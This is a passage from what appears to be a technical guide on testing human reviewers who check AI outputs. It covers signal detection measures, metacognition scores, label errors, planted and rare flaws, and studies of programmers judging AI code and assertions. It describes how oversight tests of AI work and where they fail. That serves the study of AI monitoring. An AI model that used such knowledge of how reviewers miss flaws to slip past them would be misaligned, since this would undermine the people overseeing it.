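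Suppose a company certifies the quarter of its reviewers with the highest M-ratios. If the scores have a reliability of 0.42 and follow a bell curve, only about 44% of those reviewers would be in the top quarter on a retest another day. Random selection would give 25%. The reviewer with 200 verdicts and an M-ratio of 0.8 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.2, so whether she was certified would depend mostly on luck. Uncorrected scores such as AUROC2 are more reliable, at about 0.7, but perhaps only because they partly measure *d'*, which had a reliability of 0.84.

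Average confidence, by contrast, is very stable. In Rahnev's analysis, its reliability was above 0.86 even with 50 decisions. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 people played a 40-decision game 15 times over eight weeks, and their average confidence had a reliability of 0.86. A manager can therefore quickly learn who tends to be confident, but may mistake this for knowing whose confidence to trust.

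Comparing two interfaces is much more feasible, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel when averaged. Suppose 50 reviewers each judge 100 outputs with each interface. If each M-ratio has a standard error of 0.3, the difference between one reviewer's two scores has a standard error of 0.42, but the average difference across all 50 reviewers has a standard error of 0.06. The comparison would usually detect a true difference of 0.2 between the interfaces. Reviewers should use both interfaces on the same day and in varying order, since people's scores also drift. Rahnev recommends at least 100 decisions per person for such comparisons and 400 for research on differences between people.

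The reliability of scores may also depend on whether reviewers give their answer and their confidence together. In Guggenmos's analysis, the average split-half correlation for M-ratio was 0.83 in studies where people gave both in a single response, and 0.51 where they rated confidence afterwards. This conflicts with the anagram experiment, in which rating afterwards made confidence more informative. The figures come from different studies that weren't designed to test this question, so a tester who needs individual scores should try both formats first.

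M-ratio may also be distorted when reviewers give only a single rating, from "surely sound" to "surely flawed". *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) examined language models that answered factual questions and stated their confidence, without making a separate two-way decision. M-ratio calculated from such data is close to 1 by construction. The remaining variation ranked the models almost exactly by the slope of their ROC curves (a rank correlation of 0.95), which reflects unequal variances.

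### False alarms in the statistics

Even with a suitable score, the wrong statistical test can indicate a difference between two teams where there is none. Simulations based on 46 datasets from the Confidence Database estimated how often this happens. Each of 5,000 simulated experiments drew two groups at random from the same people, so any significant difference was a false positive. A sound test should produce a false positive about 5% of the time.

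AUROC2, gamma and meta-*d'* passed with ordinary *t*-tests. For raw M-ratios, a *t*-test gave fewer than 5% false positives, which means it would also miss more real differences. This is likely because extreme ratios make the groups look more variable than they are. Taking logarithms or comparing ranks solved the problem.

Fitting Fleming's hierarchical model to each group separately gave slightly too many false positives, because the model pulls each person's estimate towards the average of their own group and so pushes the two groups apart. Fitting one model to everyone, with the difference between the groups as a parameter, brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. A form of logistic regression that predicts whether a verdict is right from the confidence given to it did worst. If the model assumes that confidence is equally informative for everyone in a group, a few unusual people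 can create an apparent difference between groups, and false positives rise dramatically. Letting the relationship between confidence and accuracy vary from person to person fixes this.

Trying several scores and reporting whichever is significant also produces false positives. The false positive rate was about 8% with two scores and 17% to 18% with nine. Software such as *metasignal* makes this more tempting by offering many scores at once. Rahnev recommends using more than one score, which is safe if the tester names the main one in advance and reports them all.

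### Whether M-ratio should remain the default

Rahnev concludes that M-ratio is still a good default, because every alternative is either no better overall or clearly worse on something important. The strongest alternatives were meta-noise and the corrected versions of gamma and phi. He expects meta-noise or another measure based on an explicit model of confidence to replace M-ratio eventually, but for now meta-noise takes more computation and its code runs only in Matlab.

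Critics object that M-ratio already depends on a model, though its users seldom say which. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) simulated people under six models of how confidence arises. M-ratio was unaffected by *d'*, response bias and the cut-offs for confidence in only one model, where people base their confidence on a fresh sample of evidence, independent of the evidence behind their choice. Under the other five, these factors distorted M-ratio for at least some settings, and with settings fitted to real data, their correlations with M-ratio ranged from negligible to very large.

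These simulations are compatible with Rahnev's small effects, because M-ratio may work well in the perceptual experiments he analysed and badly where people form their confidence differently. Nobody knows which model describes a person reading code, so a tester who finds a higher M-ratio with one interface should check whether *d'*, *c* or average confidence also changed. *New look at computing meta-d’ for confidence judgements* argues, more basically, that the standard algorithm is correct only when meta-*d'* equals *d'*, and proposes a replacement.

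Rahnev warns against treating an M-ratio below 1 as proof that evidence was lost between the verdict and the rating. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have questioned whether M-ratio is independent of skill and bias, but still recommends using the meta-*d'* framework for AI systems whenever possible.

Several of the proposed replacements use information theory, as Dayan's meta-*I* does. Meyen, Göppert and Franz, in *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, argue for this approach because measures built on a signal detection model can fail to separate skill at the task from skill at judging oneself. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* proposes relative metainformation (RMI), which divides meta-*I* by its largest possible value at the person's accuracy:

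$$\text{RMI} = \frac{\text{meta-}I}{\text{max info} - \text{min info}}$$

The reviewer with 200 verdicts, 75% of them right, has a meta-*I* of 0.053 bits. If half of the outputs are flawed and she judges both kinds equally well, her verdicts provide at least 0.19 bits about whether an output is flawed. They would provide 0.50 bits if she were certain and right about half of the outputs and guessed on the rest. Her RMI is her meta-*I* divided by the difference between these two values, 0.053/0.31, or 0.17.

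That upper limit comes from the most extreme mixture of easy and hard items, so RMI doesn't remove the inflation that mixed difficulty causes. The reviewer who only noticed which changes were hard would get an RMI of zero within each group but 0.55 overall.

Evidence on how these measures perform is still limited. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* reports two face-matching experiments in which several of them correlated strongly with M-ratio. This suggests that they measure much the same thing as M-ratio, but not that they avoid its faults. Knecht, Franz and Meyen, in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, plan to apply Rahnev's tests to them, which would allow a direct comparison.

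Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, handle changing difficulty in another way. They fit one model to a person's choices and another to the person's confidence, then run both models on the task. The score is the ratio of the two models' performances. In a game where the value of the options kept changing, neither overall performance nor average confidence affected the score. Using this method for code review would require a model that could review the code and imitate a particular person's verdicts, which is impractical for most employers.

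### From dots to documents

Nearly all of these figures come from people making quick choices between two options, hundreds of times. All six of Rahnev's datasets are of this kind. He expects the results to extend to memory and problem solving but says researchers still have to confirm this. He also assumed equal variances, which is doubtful for flawed and sound outputs, and left out anyone who was right less than 60% of the time. On a balanced test, a *d'* of 0.3 corresponds to 56% correct, so he would have excluded many people who judge AI answers.

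A reviewer chooses between two verdicts but may have to check dozens of passages first. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), describes a loosely similar task in an experiment by Baldassi and colleagues. People looked for one tilted pattern among up to 15 upright ones and said which way it leaned. When there were more patterns, they made more mistakes and were more confident in them. Baldassi and colleagues' explanation is that each pattern looks slightly tilted by chance, and with more patterns, the most misleading one tends to look more tilted. A long document could mislead a reviewer in the same way, since one of its many sound passages may happen to look badly wrong. She would then confidently reject the document, and her AUROC2 might be lower than on short documents even if she judged each passage equally well.

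Collecting the required number of decisions is also far harder. A participant can judge 400 grids of letters in under an hour, but 400 code reviews of ten minutes each would take 67 hours. If each person did six tasks, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a tester would need 17 people to collect 100 decisions and could estimate confidence sensitivity only for the group.

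## Building a test: flawed outputs, ground truth and number of judgments

When each judgment takes minutes, a tester can collect only a few hundred, so the choice of outputs and the accuracy of their labels matter.

### What counts as flawed

A tester can often find out whether code is flawed by running it. For a contract summary or a message to a patient, someone has to decide how bad an imperfection must be to count as a flaw. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for marking work done with AI. An error is serious if it is in the delivered work or the record of how the AI was used, it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, a marker can point to it, and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. The last condition suits an exam for job candidates, but in a test of overseers it would exclude ordinary mistakes that they should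 also catch. When a marker is unsure, the test's owner decides, and later markers apply that ruling to similar cases.

Experts will still disagree about some outputs. Dropping every disputed output removes the borderline cases, which makes the test easier than the job and *d'* too high. Test designers can instead keep these outputs and give every output a severity score, such as the share of experts who would reject it, so that they don't have to set a cutoff for "flawed". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which measures when language models choose to act, uses a graded score of this kind. The slope of the model's yes-rate against the score replaces *d'*, and the score at which the yes-rate crosses 50% replaces *c*. Suppose two reviewers both reject half of the outputs with a severity of 5 out of 10. One goes from rejecting 10% to rejecting 90% between severities 4 and 6, and the other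 between 2 and 8. The first is more sensitive because their rejection rate rises more steeply with severity.

If the tester sorts outputs into flawed and sound, some labels will be wrong. The group labelled flawed will then contain some sound outputs, which the reviewer rejects less often, and the group labelled sound will contain some flawed ones, which she rejects more often. This brings the two measured rejection rates closer together. The table shows the effect on a reviewer with a true *d'* of 2 who rejects 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones.

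| Test | Wrong labels | Measured hit rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half flawed | None | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Half flawed | 10% | 77% | 23% | 1.5 |
| 2% flawed | 1% | 62% | 16% | 1.3 |

Label errors do the most damage when flaws are rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a 1% error rate will mislabel about ten sound outputs as flawed, and these will make up about a third of all outputs labeled as flawed. The tester should therefore start by rechecking the outputs with that label.

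This assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. If both miss the same well-hidden flaws, label errors can make the reviewer look better than she is. Suppose a test contains 100 flawed outputs, and the labeller and the reviewer both miss the flaws in 20 of them. If the reviewer catches 60 of the other 80, her measured hit rate is 75%, although she caught only 60% of the flawed outputs.

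### Accepted outputs that nobody checks

In ordinary work, a team usually learns whether rejected outputs were actually flawed, because someone has to fix them. Accepted outputs go into use, and often nobody checks them again. This causes a distortion that statisticians call verification bias.

The discerning but fallible reviewer sees 1,000 code changes, 100 of them flawed, and rejects 60 flawed changes and 90 sound ones. If the team checks only those 150 changes, every change it knows to be flawed or sound is one she rejected, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate both appear to be 100%.

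Checking a random tenth of the 850 accepted changes would turn up about four flawed ones and 81 sound ones. Adding these to the rejected changes without weighting them would give a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 53%. The reviewer's *d'* would be 1.5, nearly correct, but her *c* would be −0.8 instead of +0.5, making her look quick to reject when she is slow to. The team can correct this by counting each checked acceptance ten times, since it stands for ten accepted changes. The result is still imprecise because it depends on about four misses found in the sample. Chance alone could put the estimated hit rate anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%.

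User reports of problems are a poor substitute for a random sample. Users soon notice a crash but may not notice a slightly wrong total for years, so the reports would mostly cover the missed flaws that were easiest to see.

### Planted and natural flaws

Flaws that an AI produced on its own are the most realistic. But a collection of them includes only the flaws that someone found, and the flawed outputs may differ from the sound ones in length, subject and style. If the tester plants a flaw instead, the tester knows exactly where it is and can prepare a sound version and a flawed version of the same output, showing each reviewer only one. The tester must first check the original carefully, because an AI draft may already contain a mistake, and a reviewer who rejected the "sound" version for that mistake would be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

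Asking an AI to write the flaws may not work. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes an exam whose designers told their model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials. The model refused all five times, and sometimes it gave away the trick by explaining why. The designers now use a program to insert errors into the model's replies. These errors are types common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content.

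A test should include both omissions and false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking clinical notes were especially prone to miss omissions. It contrasts this with an earlier study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a test with only false statements would probably overstate how well a model overseer detects flaws.

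Airports have long used planted flaws. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the combined images. They judged that 34% looked wrong, either because the object was badly placed, for example passing through the heel of a shoe, or because the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

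Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the inserted threats. Even if they had detected every unrealistic image, they would still have detected about 82% of the realistic ones, so unrealistic images can explain only a small part of the high score. A more serious weakness is that airports judge screeners only on their hit rate, so a screener who stopped every bag would pass. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain.

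People can sometimes spot a flaw planted in a document from superficial cues, such as a different spelling convention or a number with too many decimal places. To check for this, researchers can show a few people the outputs without the source material they would need to find the flaws. If they can still pick out the flawed versions, planting the flaws has introduced such cues.

Another check is to give the test to an AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution*, a model with access to the source material corrected every error in a draft in all 15 runs across two tests. A reviewer who pasted such a task into a chatbot would get a perfect score without reading anything. That score is fine if the employer wants to know how well the reviewer and the chatbot work together, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's own ability. A few failed runs are weak evidence that the AI can't do the task. Five failures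 in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and it takes 29 in a row to show that the rate is below 10%.

The test should also allow the same amount of checking as the job does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted defects in AI drafts based on company accounts and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them, varying how many lines of the accounts it could look up. The model caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer was the same each time, so a hit rate measured with a generous time limit would poorly predict how well someone does with three minutes per document.

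### Rejecting for the right reason

The tester should ask reviewers what is wrong with each code change they reject, and count a hit only if they name the planted flaw. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects 20% of changes at random and invents a reason each time would get credit for catching 20% of the flawed ones. Those rejections are of little use, because the coding agent would fix the imaginary problem and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in it. Reasons also help to explain false alarms, as they did for the language models that Chen and colleagues tested.

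This stricter hit rate doesn't fit the usual formula for *d'*. The random reviewer would have a hit rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which would give her a negative *d'*, as if she were worse than chance. The tester can report the stricter hit rate separately and calculate *d'* from all rejections. For long documents, it may be better to have reviewers mark the passages they think are wrong. The hit rate is then the share of flawed passages marked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound passages marked. Someone who marks at random gets equal rates and a *d'* of zero.

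### Rare flaws

A test with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs is efficient, but few jobs have such an even split. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

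Most of the low-prevalence effect comes from a shift in the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets were present on about half of the trials with searches in which they were present on at most 30%, usually 2% to 5%. With rare targets, *c* was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), meaning that people needed more evidence before reporting a target. These are standard deviations of the scores in each study, so *c* itself did not rise by 1.80. The difference in *d'* was 0.13 standard deviations and not significant. The shift in *c* was larger in smaller studies, and Caruso and colleagues could get the necessary data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, so the true shift may be smaller, though its direction is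 hardly in doubt.

Individual experiments sometimes find a loss of sensitivity. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports one, but it was very small compared with the change in the criterion.

If a reviewer's *d'* is the same on the job as in the test but her *c* is different, the two rates from a balanced test can be badly wrong for the job. Suppose her *d'* is 2 in both, but her *c* rises from 0 in the test to 1 at work, where 2% of outputs are flawed.

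| Per 1,000 outputs, 20 flawed | Flaws caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the balanced test | 17 | 156 |
| At work | 10 | 22 |

The tester can correct the prediction using the overseer's rejection rate at work, which can be measured without ground truth. With a *d'* of 2 and 2% flawed outputs, the overseer would reject 17% of all outputs at a *c* of 0 and 3.2% at a *c* of 1. So once a test has established *d'*, the tester can infer the overseer's threshold from her rejection rate and a reasonable estimate of the base rate.

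*XRIndex*, which describes a short test for finding people suited to X-ray screening, relies on similar reasoning. Half of the images in its screening task contained threats, and *XRIndex* argues that the test should still identify able people because the rarity of threats seems to affect *c* and not *d'*. This is plausible for ranking people, but it doesn't show that their hit rates will carry over to settings where threats are rare.

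A change in *c* can also have more than one cause. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which people have one threshold for calling an item a target and another for giving up the search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. A reviewer who stops reading halfway will catch fewer flaws and raise fewer false alarms, so she can appear to require stronger evidence before flagging a flaw. Telling her to be more suspicious would not help her catch flaws in pages she never reads. Recording how long she spends on each output and how far she scrolls helps distinguish stopping early from requiring stronger evidence.

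### How a test changes the threshold

Feedback during a test can make the prevalence effect larger. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift in *c* was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they were right. People who hear "correct, nothing there" dozens of times learn how rare targets are. Without feedback, people who sort items along a continuum, such as faces from friendly to threatening, sometimes widen the rare category instead. Reviewers who rarely see a serious flaw might begin to reject outputs for small blemishes. A tester who wants to know how reviewers behave at work should give them only the feedback they would get there.

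In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) changed people's thresholds by varying only the choice of feedback items. On a medical labelling platform, 290 people judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these were cancerous. For the remaining third, people saw the right answer after judging, and either 20% or 50% of these images were cancerous. People whose feedback images were 50% cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells among the images without feedback and raised more false alarms.

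Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because rarity affects them all in the same way. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of the images showed cancer, and individuals missed 51% of those. The majority verdict of seven people missed slightly more.

Planting flaws in real work changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For some students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays, all with a T and followed by feedback, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the original targets than they did without the extra displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended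 on how often the extra displays contained it. So if a company plants only security holes, its reviewers may get better at finding security holes but improve little at finding other flaws. Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to a better-directed search rather than a lower criterion for reporting a target. False alarms were so rare in the first experiment (about 1%) that a small shift in the criterion would have been hard to detect, but eye tracking in a third experiment supported the search explanation.

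An employer may welcome this side effect, as airports do. A tester who wants to measure people's performance without changing it has to plant few flaws and wait longer for enough data. The test report should also include whatever people were told about the base rate. Even the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more lines when its instructions stated a higher error rate.

### An AI that favours a rare disease

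How developers trained the AI can also make a base rate misleading. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Each person judged 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with an AI whose training data was about 90% dengue, which the researchers call class imbalance. Both AIs were wrong on exactly half of the cases, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when flaws are rare.

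With the balanced AI, people followed 55% of the right advice they had disagreed with and resisted 58% of the wrong advice. With the unbalanced AI, they followed only 12% of the right advice and resisted 75% of the wrong advice. von Felten and colleagues conclude that class imbalance disrupted people's ability to rely on the AI appropriately. Converting the average rates into *d'* and *c* separates two changes:

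| AI | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 58% | 45% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Unbalanced | 75% | 88% | −0.5 | −0.9 |

People became much more willing to reject the unbalanced AI's advice, and they rejected its correct advice more often than its incorrect advice. A likely reason is that many of its correct answers were dengue, which the instructions had described as very rare in Europe.

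The experiment also looked for base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing advice, people chose influenza about as often as a cold, although the instructions said that colds were more common. They correctly chose dengue less often than a cold. People working with the unbalanced AI chose dengue more often after seeing its advice and, as the session went on, before seeing it too. von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias reinforcing the human one. But the cases did not follow the stated base rates. The balanced set contained the three diseases in equal shares and the unbalanced set contained extra dengue, so someone who used the stated rates would have done worse. A test of oversight should avoid this conflict by making the mix of outputs match what reviewers are told.

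### The standard error of *d'*

Because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from separate outputs, their errors add up. If *n*<sub>F</sub> is the number of flawed outputs and *n*<sub>S</sub> the number of sound ones, the standard error of *d'* is approximately

$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_F\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_S\,\varphi(z(F))^2}}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Each numerator, divided by the number of outputs, is the usual sampling variance of a proportion. Dividing by the squared height converts it to the *z* scale, where the same error in a rate matters more if the rate is close to 0 or 1.

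Suppose a reviewer rejects 14 of 20 flawed outputs and 18 of 180 sound ones. Her hit rate is 0.7 and her false-alarm rate 0.1, so *d'* = 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 before rounding. The heights of the curve are 0.348 and 0.175, which give

$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{20 \times 0.121} + \frac{0.09}{180 \times 0.0308}} = \sqrt{0.087 + 0.016} = 0.32$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.4, which spans modest to very good ability. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 20 flawed outputs.

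| Flawed outputs | Sound outputs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.32 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.30 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.22 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

Adding 800 sound outputs to the first test would hardly improve it, but replacing 80 of its sound outputs with flawed ones would cut the standard error of *d'* by a third. The best split of 200 outputs for this reviewer is 87 flawed and 113 sound, which is barely better than an equal split. The standard error of *c* is always half that of *d'*, so it is 0.11 with the equal split.

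Comparing two reviewers takes far more data. With 100 outputs of each kind per reviewer, the difference between their *d'* values has a standard error of about 0.3, so a difference would have to be at least about 0.6 to be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3, each reviewer would have to judge roughly 800 flawed and 800 sound outputs. The formula is also unreliable when a test produces only a few misses or false alarms, and if either count is zero, it needs an adjustment such as the log-linear correction.

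### Outputs are a sample too

The standard error above is calculated as if every flawed output were equally hard to judge. Real flaws, such as the silent defects in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, vary widely in how hard they are to judge.

Suppose detection rates for different flaws have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and 1,000 reviewers each judge the same ten flawed outputs. Treating the 10,000 verdicts as independent gives the average detection rate a standard error of half a point. But ten flaws are a small sample of all the flaws an AI might produce, and this alone adds a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. Recruiting more reviewers would not reduce it. If the results are meant to apply to new reviewers and new outputs, the analysis needs to treat both as random samples.

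Differences between outputs also affect comparisons of people, because one reviewer may be good at spotting flaws in database code and another in page layout. *Measuring the Human Contribution* gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to reach a desired reliability *r*. In simplified form, it is

$$n \geq \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\text{variance of one person's scores from task to task}}{\text{variance between people}}$$

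where the first variance leaves out differences in difficulty that affect everyone equally. If it is ten times the second, a reliability of 0.8 takes 40 tasks.

A probit mixed model handles people and outputs together and estimates *d'* and *c* directly. Code each flawed output as *x* = +½ and each sound one as *x* = −½. For person *i* and output *j*, the model is

$$z\big(P(\text{reject})\big) = -c + d'x_j + a_i + b_i x_j + w_j$$

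The first two terms are the signal detection model from earlier. They give *z*(*H*) = −*c* + *d'*/2 for a flawed output and *z*(*F*) = −*c* − *d'*/2 for a sound one. The other terms are random effects, meaning the model estimates how much they vary. A reviewer with a high *a* rejects more outputs of both kinds, and one with a high *b* is better than average at telling flawed from sound. Reviewers reject an output with a high *w* more often than others of its kind, perhaps because it is a sound change that uses an unfamiliar library.

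To compare two interfaces, let *g* be 0 for the old one and 1 for the new one, and add two terms:

$$-(\text{change in } c)\,g + (\text{change in } d')\,g\,x_j$$

The analysis then shows whether the new interface made reviewers better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones or only more willing to reject outputs, with a confidence interval for each change. If every output appears in a flawed and a sound version, the model should also let the effect of *x* vary between outputs, since some planted flaws are more obvious than others. Standard statistical software can fit the model to a table with one row per verdict. The model can still estimate the ability of a reviewer who caught every flaw, because it bases the estimate partly on the rest of the group.

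The model's *d'* describes a typical reviewer judging a typical output, and is higher than the *d'* from pooled counts. If the *a* and *w* terms together have a standard deviation of 0.75, a *d'* of 2 in the model corresponds to 2/√(1 + 0.75²), or 1.6, in the pooled data. Two studies could therefore report different values for the same ability because one used the model and the other pooled its counts.

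### Too few mistakes to measure confidence

A test of whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones needs enough of both. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran into this problem in an experiment on whether people lose skills by relying on AI. Their 704 participants practised ten fraction problems, which most could do with an AI assistant, and then solved six more without help. After each practice problem, some participants got feedback on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice. They asked it for complete answers less often and did somewhat better on the final test, though the 95% interval for the improvement just includes zero. Participants who had the assistant without this feedback did not score significantly lower than those who had no assistant.

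Maier and colleagues treat participants as a random sample but the six problems as fixed, so their intervals cover new people solving the same problems but don't account for variation between problems. This matters less for fraction problems, which the researchers built from templates, than it would for software defects.

Participants also rated their confidence in each of the six answers, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate each person's AUC, the same measure as AUROC2. AUC compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, so it can't be calculated for someone who got all six right or all six wrong. In the control group, which never had the assistant, this applied to 64 of 146 people. Across the whole experiment, the researchers had to leave out 303 of 704 people.

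If everyone in the control group had had the group's average 65% chance of solving each problem, only about 8% would have had no AUC. The actual share was 44%, largely because people differed so much in skill. The calculation therefore tends to exclude the most and least able people, and it excluded a smaller share, 35%, of a group that earned fewer points for answers obtained with more help. Although the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, those who remained were no longer random samples. The remaining AUCs were also very rough, because someone with one mistake has only five pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. The average AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 across the groups, with no significant difference, but an experiment like this could easily miss a real difference.

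A longer test with harder items reduces the problem, and a hierarchical model can include people who made no mistakes. The tester should still report how many people in each group had no score.

The precision of a reviewer's AUROC2 estimate depends more on the number of wrong verdicts than on the total. If a reviewer has an AUROC2 of 0.67 and 50 of her 200 verdicts are wrong, the standard error is about 0.04. If only ten are wrong, it is about 0.08. A balanced test produces mistakes much faster than a realistic one. With a *d'* of 2 and a *c* of 0, a reviewer makes about 32 mistakes in 200 verdicts on a balanced test. With 2% flawed outputs and a *c* of 1, she needs 1,000 verdicts to make as many. Of those 32 mistakes, 22 are false alarms and only ten are flawed outputs she accepted, which is too few to tell whether she feels any doubt when she makes that mistake.

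## What tests of human reviewers have found

Few experiments on AI oversight record everything needed to calculate a sensitivity score (*d'*). Dissanayake and colleagues came close with a study in which 36 programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects in a coding agent's work. They also set 72 tasks on which the agent's code was correct, but they don't report how often participants doubted or rewrote that code, so *d'* can't be calculated without the false-alarm rate.

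Participants noticed four more defects that they failed to fix, so they noticed about 45% of the defects in all. If they had found fault with 5% of the correct code, their *d'* would be 1.5. If they had found fault with 20% of it, their *d'* would be 0.7, and at 45% it would be zero.

### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did before they handed in each defective piece of code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the automatic checks, but often only in generic ways, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 tasks. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not.

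Once participants saw evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of the 35 tasks. Most misses therefore came from not looking in the right place. If a reviewer never runs a test that reveals the flaw, a flawed change looks the same to her as a sound one, and changing how strict she is won't help her tell them apart.

Participants were about equally confident whether they caught a defect or missed it, but they rated themselves more thorough after a catch (4.14 out of 5 on average) than after a miss (3.49). The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A rating was informative only when compared with that person's usual rating, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. Time on task also differed between catches and misses, as described earlier. Both clues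 are weaker than they look, because repairing a defect takes time and finding one gives people a reason to feel thorough.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised more defects. One participant said the results had made him suspect "a trap in the questions". Without false-alarm rates, we can't tell how much of the gain came from suspicion.

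### Programmers judging assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, did record both rates. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each of 86 Python programmers was asked to judge ten assertions written by language models, about half of them wrong. They rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones:

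$$d' = z(0.490) - z(0.261) \approx 0.62, \qquad c \approx 0.33$$

Kaufman and colleagues emphasise that programmers did much better on correct assertions (74% right) than on wrong ones (49%). That gap reflects a bias towards accepting assertions, but low sensitivity is the larger problem. With the same *d'* and no bias, programmers would get about 62% of each kind right, so they would catch more wrong assertions but reject 38% of the correct ones.

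Results also varied widely between functions. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, 10% of people rejected the wrong assertion and 8% rejected the correct one. For a function that matches brackets, 82% rejected each. Sensitivity was close to zero for both, but *c* was about 1.4 for the first and −0.9 for the second. Kaufman and colleagues picked these two out of 26 because the results were so lopsided, and only about 14 people judged each version of an assertion, so chance probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, a general bias towards accepting AI output can't explain why most people rejected the correct assertion about matching brackets.

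Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether people were right or wrong and whichever kind of assertion they saw. Time was more informative than confidence, as in the study of silent defects. People spent 123 seconds on wrong assertions that they rejected and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

Some assertions came with a plain English comment explaining what they checked. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve people's judgments. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than exact comments did. Accuracy was 54% with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment. If the criterion was the same, *d'* was about 0.2 with incomplete comments and 0.7 without any. Yet people were more confident with the incomplete comments (4.25 against 3.99).

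### Checking extracted information

Many office workers now check facts that an AI system has extracted from documents. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence*, used signal detection theory to study this task in two online experiments. The first varied what people learned before starting, and the second varied how the extracted information appeared on screen. Both significantly affected how well people detected errors. Without hit and false-alarm rates, these effects could reflect changes in either sensitivity or response bias.

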